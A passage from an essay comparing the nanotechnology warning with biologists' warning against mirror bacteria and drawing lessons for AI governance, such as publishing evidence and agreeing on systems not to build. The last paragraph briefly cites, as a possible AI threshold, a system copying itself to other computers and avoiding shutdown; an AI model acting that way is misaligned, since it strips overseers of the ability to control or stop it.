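| Who gave the warning | An engineer outside the relevant sciences, who wanted the technology | Biologists and chemists, some of whom had worked towards it |
| Technical case | *Nanosystems* on feasibility, six years after the warning; Freitas on the danger, fourteen years after | About 300 pages, published with the warning |
| Request | Prepare, and develop it responsibly | Do not build it |

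Above all, nanotechnology lacked people like those in the second column. Kate Adamala, one of the biologists who led the warning, had been working towards a mirror cell herself and stopped. Chemists could hardly call her ignorant of the subject or accuse her of seeking attention for a machine she hoped to sell. Publishing the technical case alongside the warning also let sceptics examine it before newspapers had settled on a version of the story.

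The warning may still be wrong, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one, and the 38 people who chose to sign it are not a representative sample of biologists. Scientists have since disagreed about where restraint should begin. A mirror ribosome, for example, would be useful for making drugs but also a large step towards a mirror cell.

AI companies and researchers could copy several parts of this. When they warn of a danger, they could publish the detailed case for it, with enough evidence for critics to find mistakes. Much of that evidence now stays inside the companies. They could agree in advance on systems that nobody should build, and investors could refuse to fund them. The people able to build such a system could publicly say that they won't. The 2025 call to ban superintelligence was partly an attempt at this.

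A clear limit is harder to set for AI. A mirror bacterium either grows or does not, whereas Anthropic and METR could look at similar figures and disagree over whether the company had reached a threshold. Some AI thresholds could be nearly as clear, such as whether a system can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The larger obstacle is what a company would lose by stopping. Adamala gave up one line of research that no investor was waiting for, but an AI company that stopped alone would lose much of its business to competitors that carried on.
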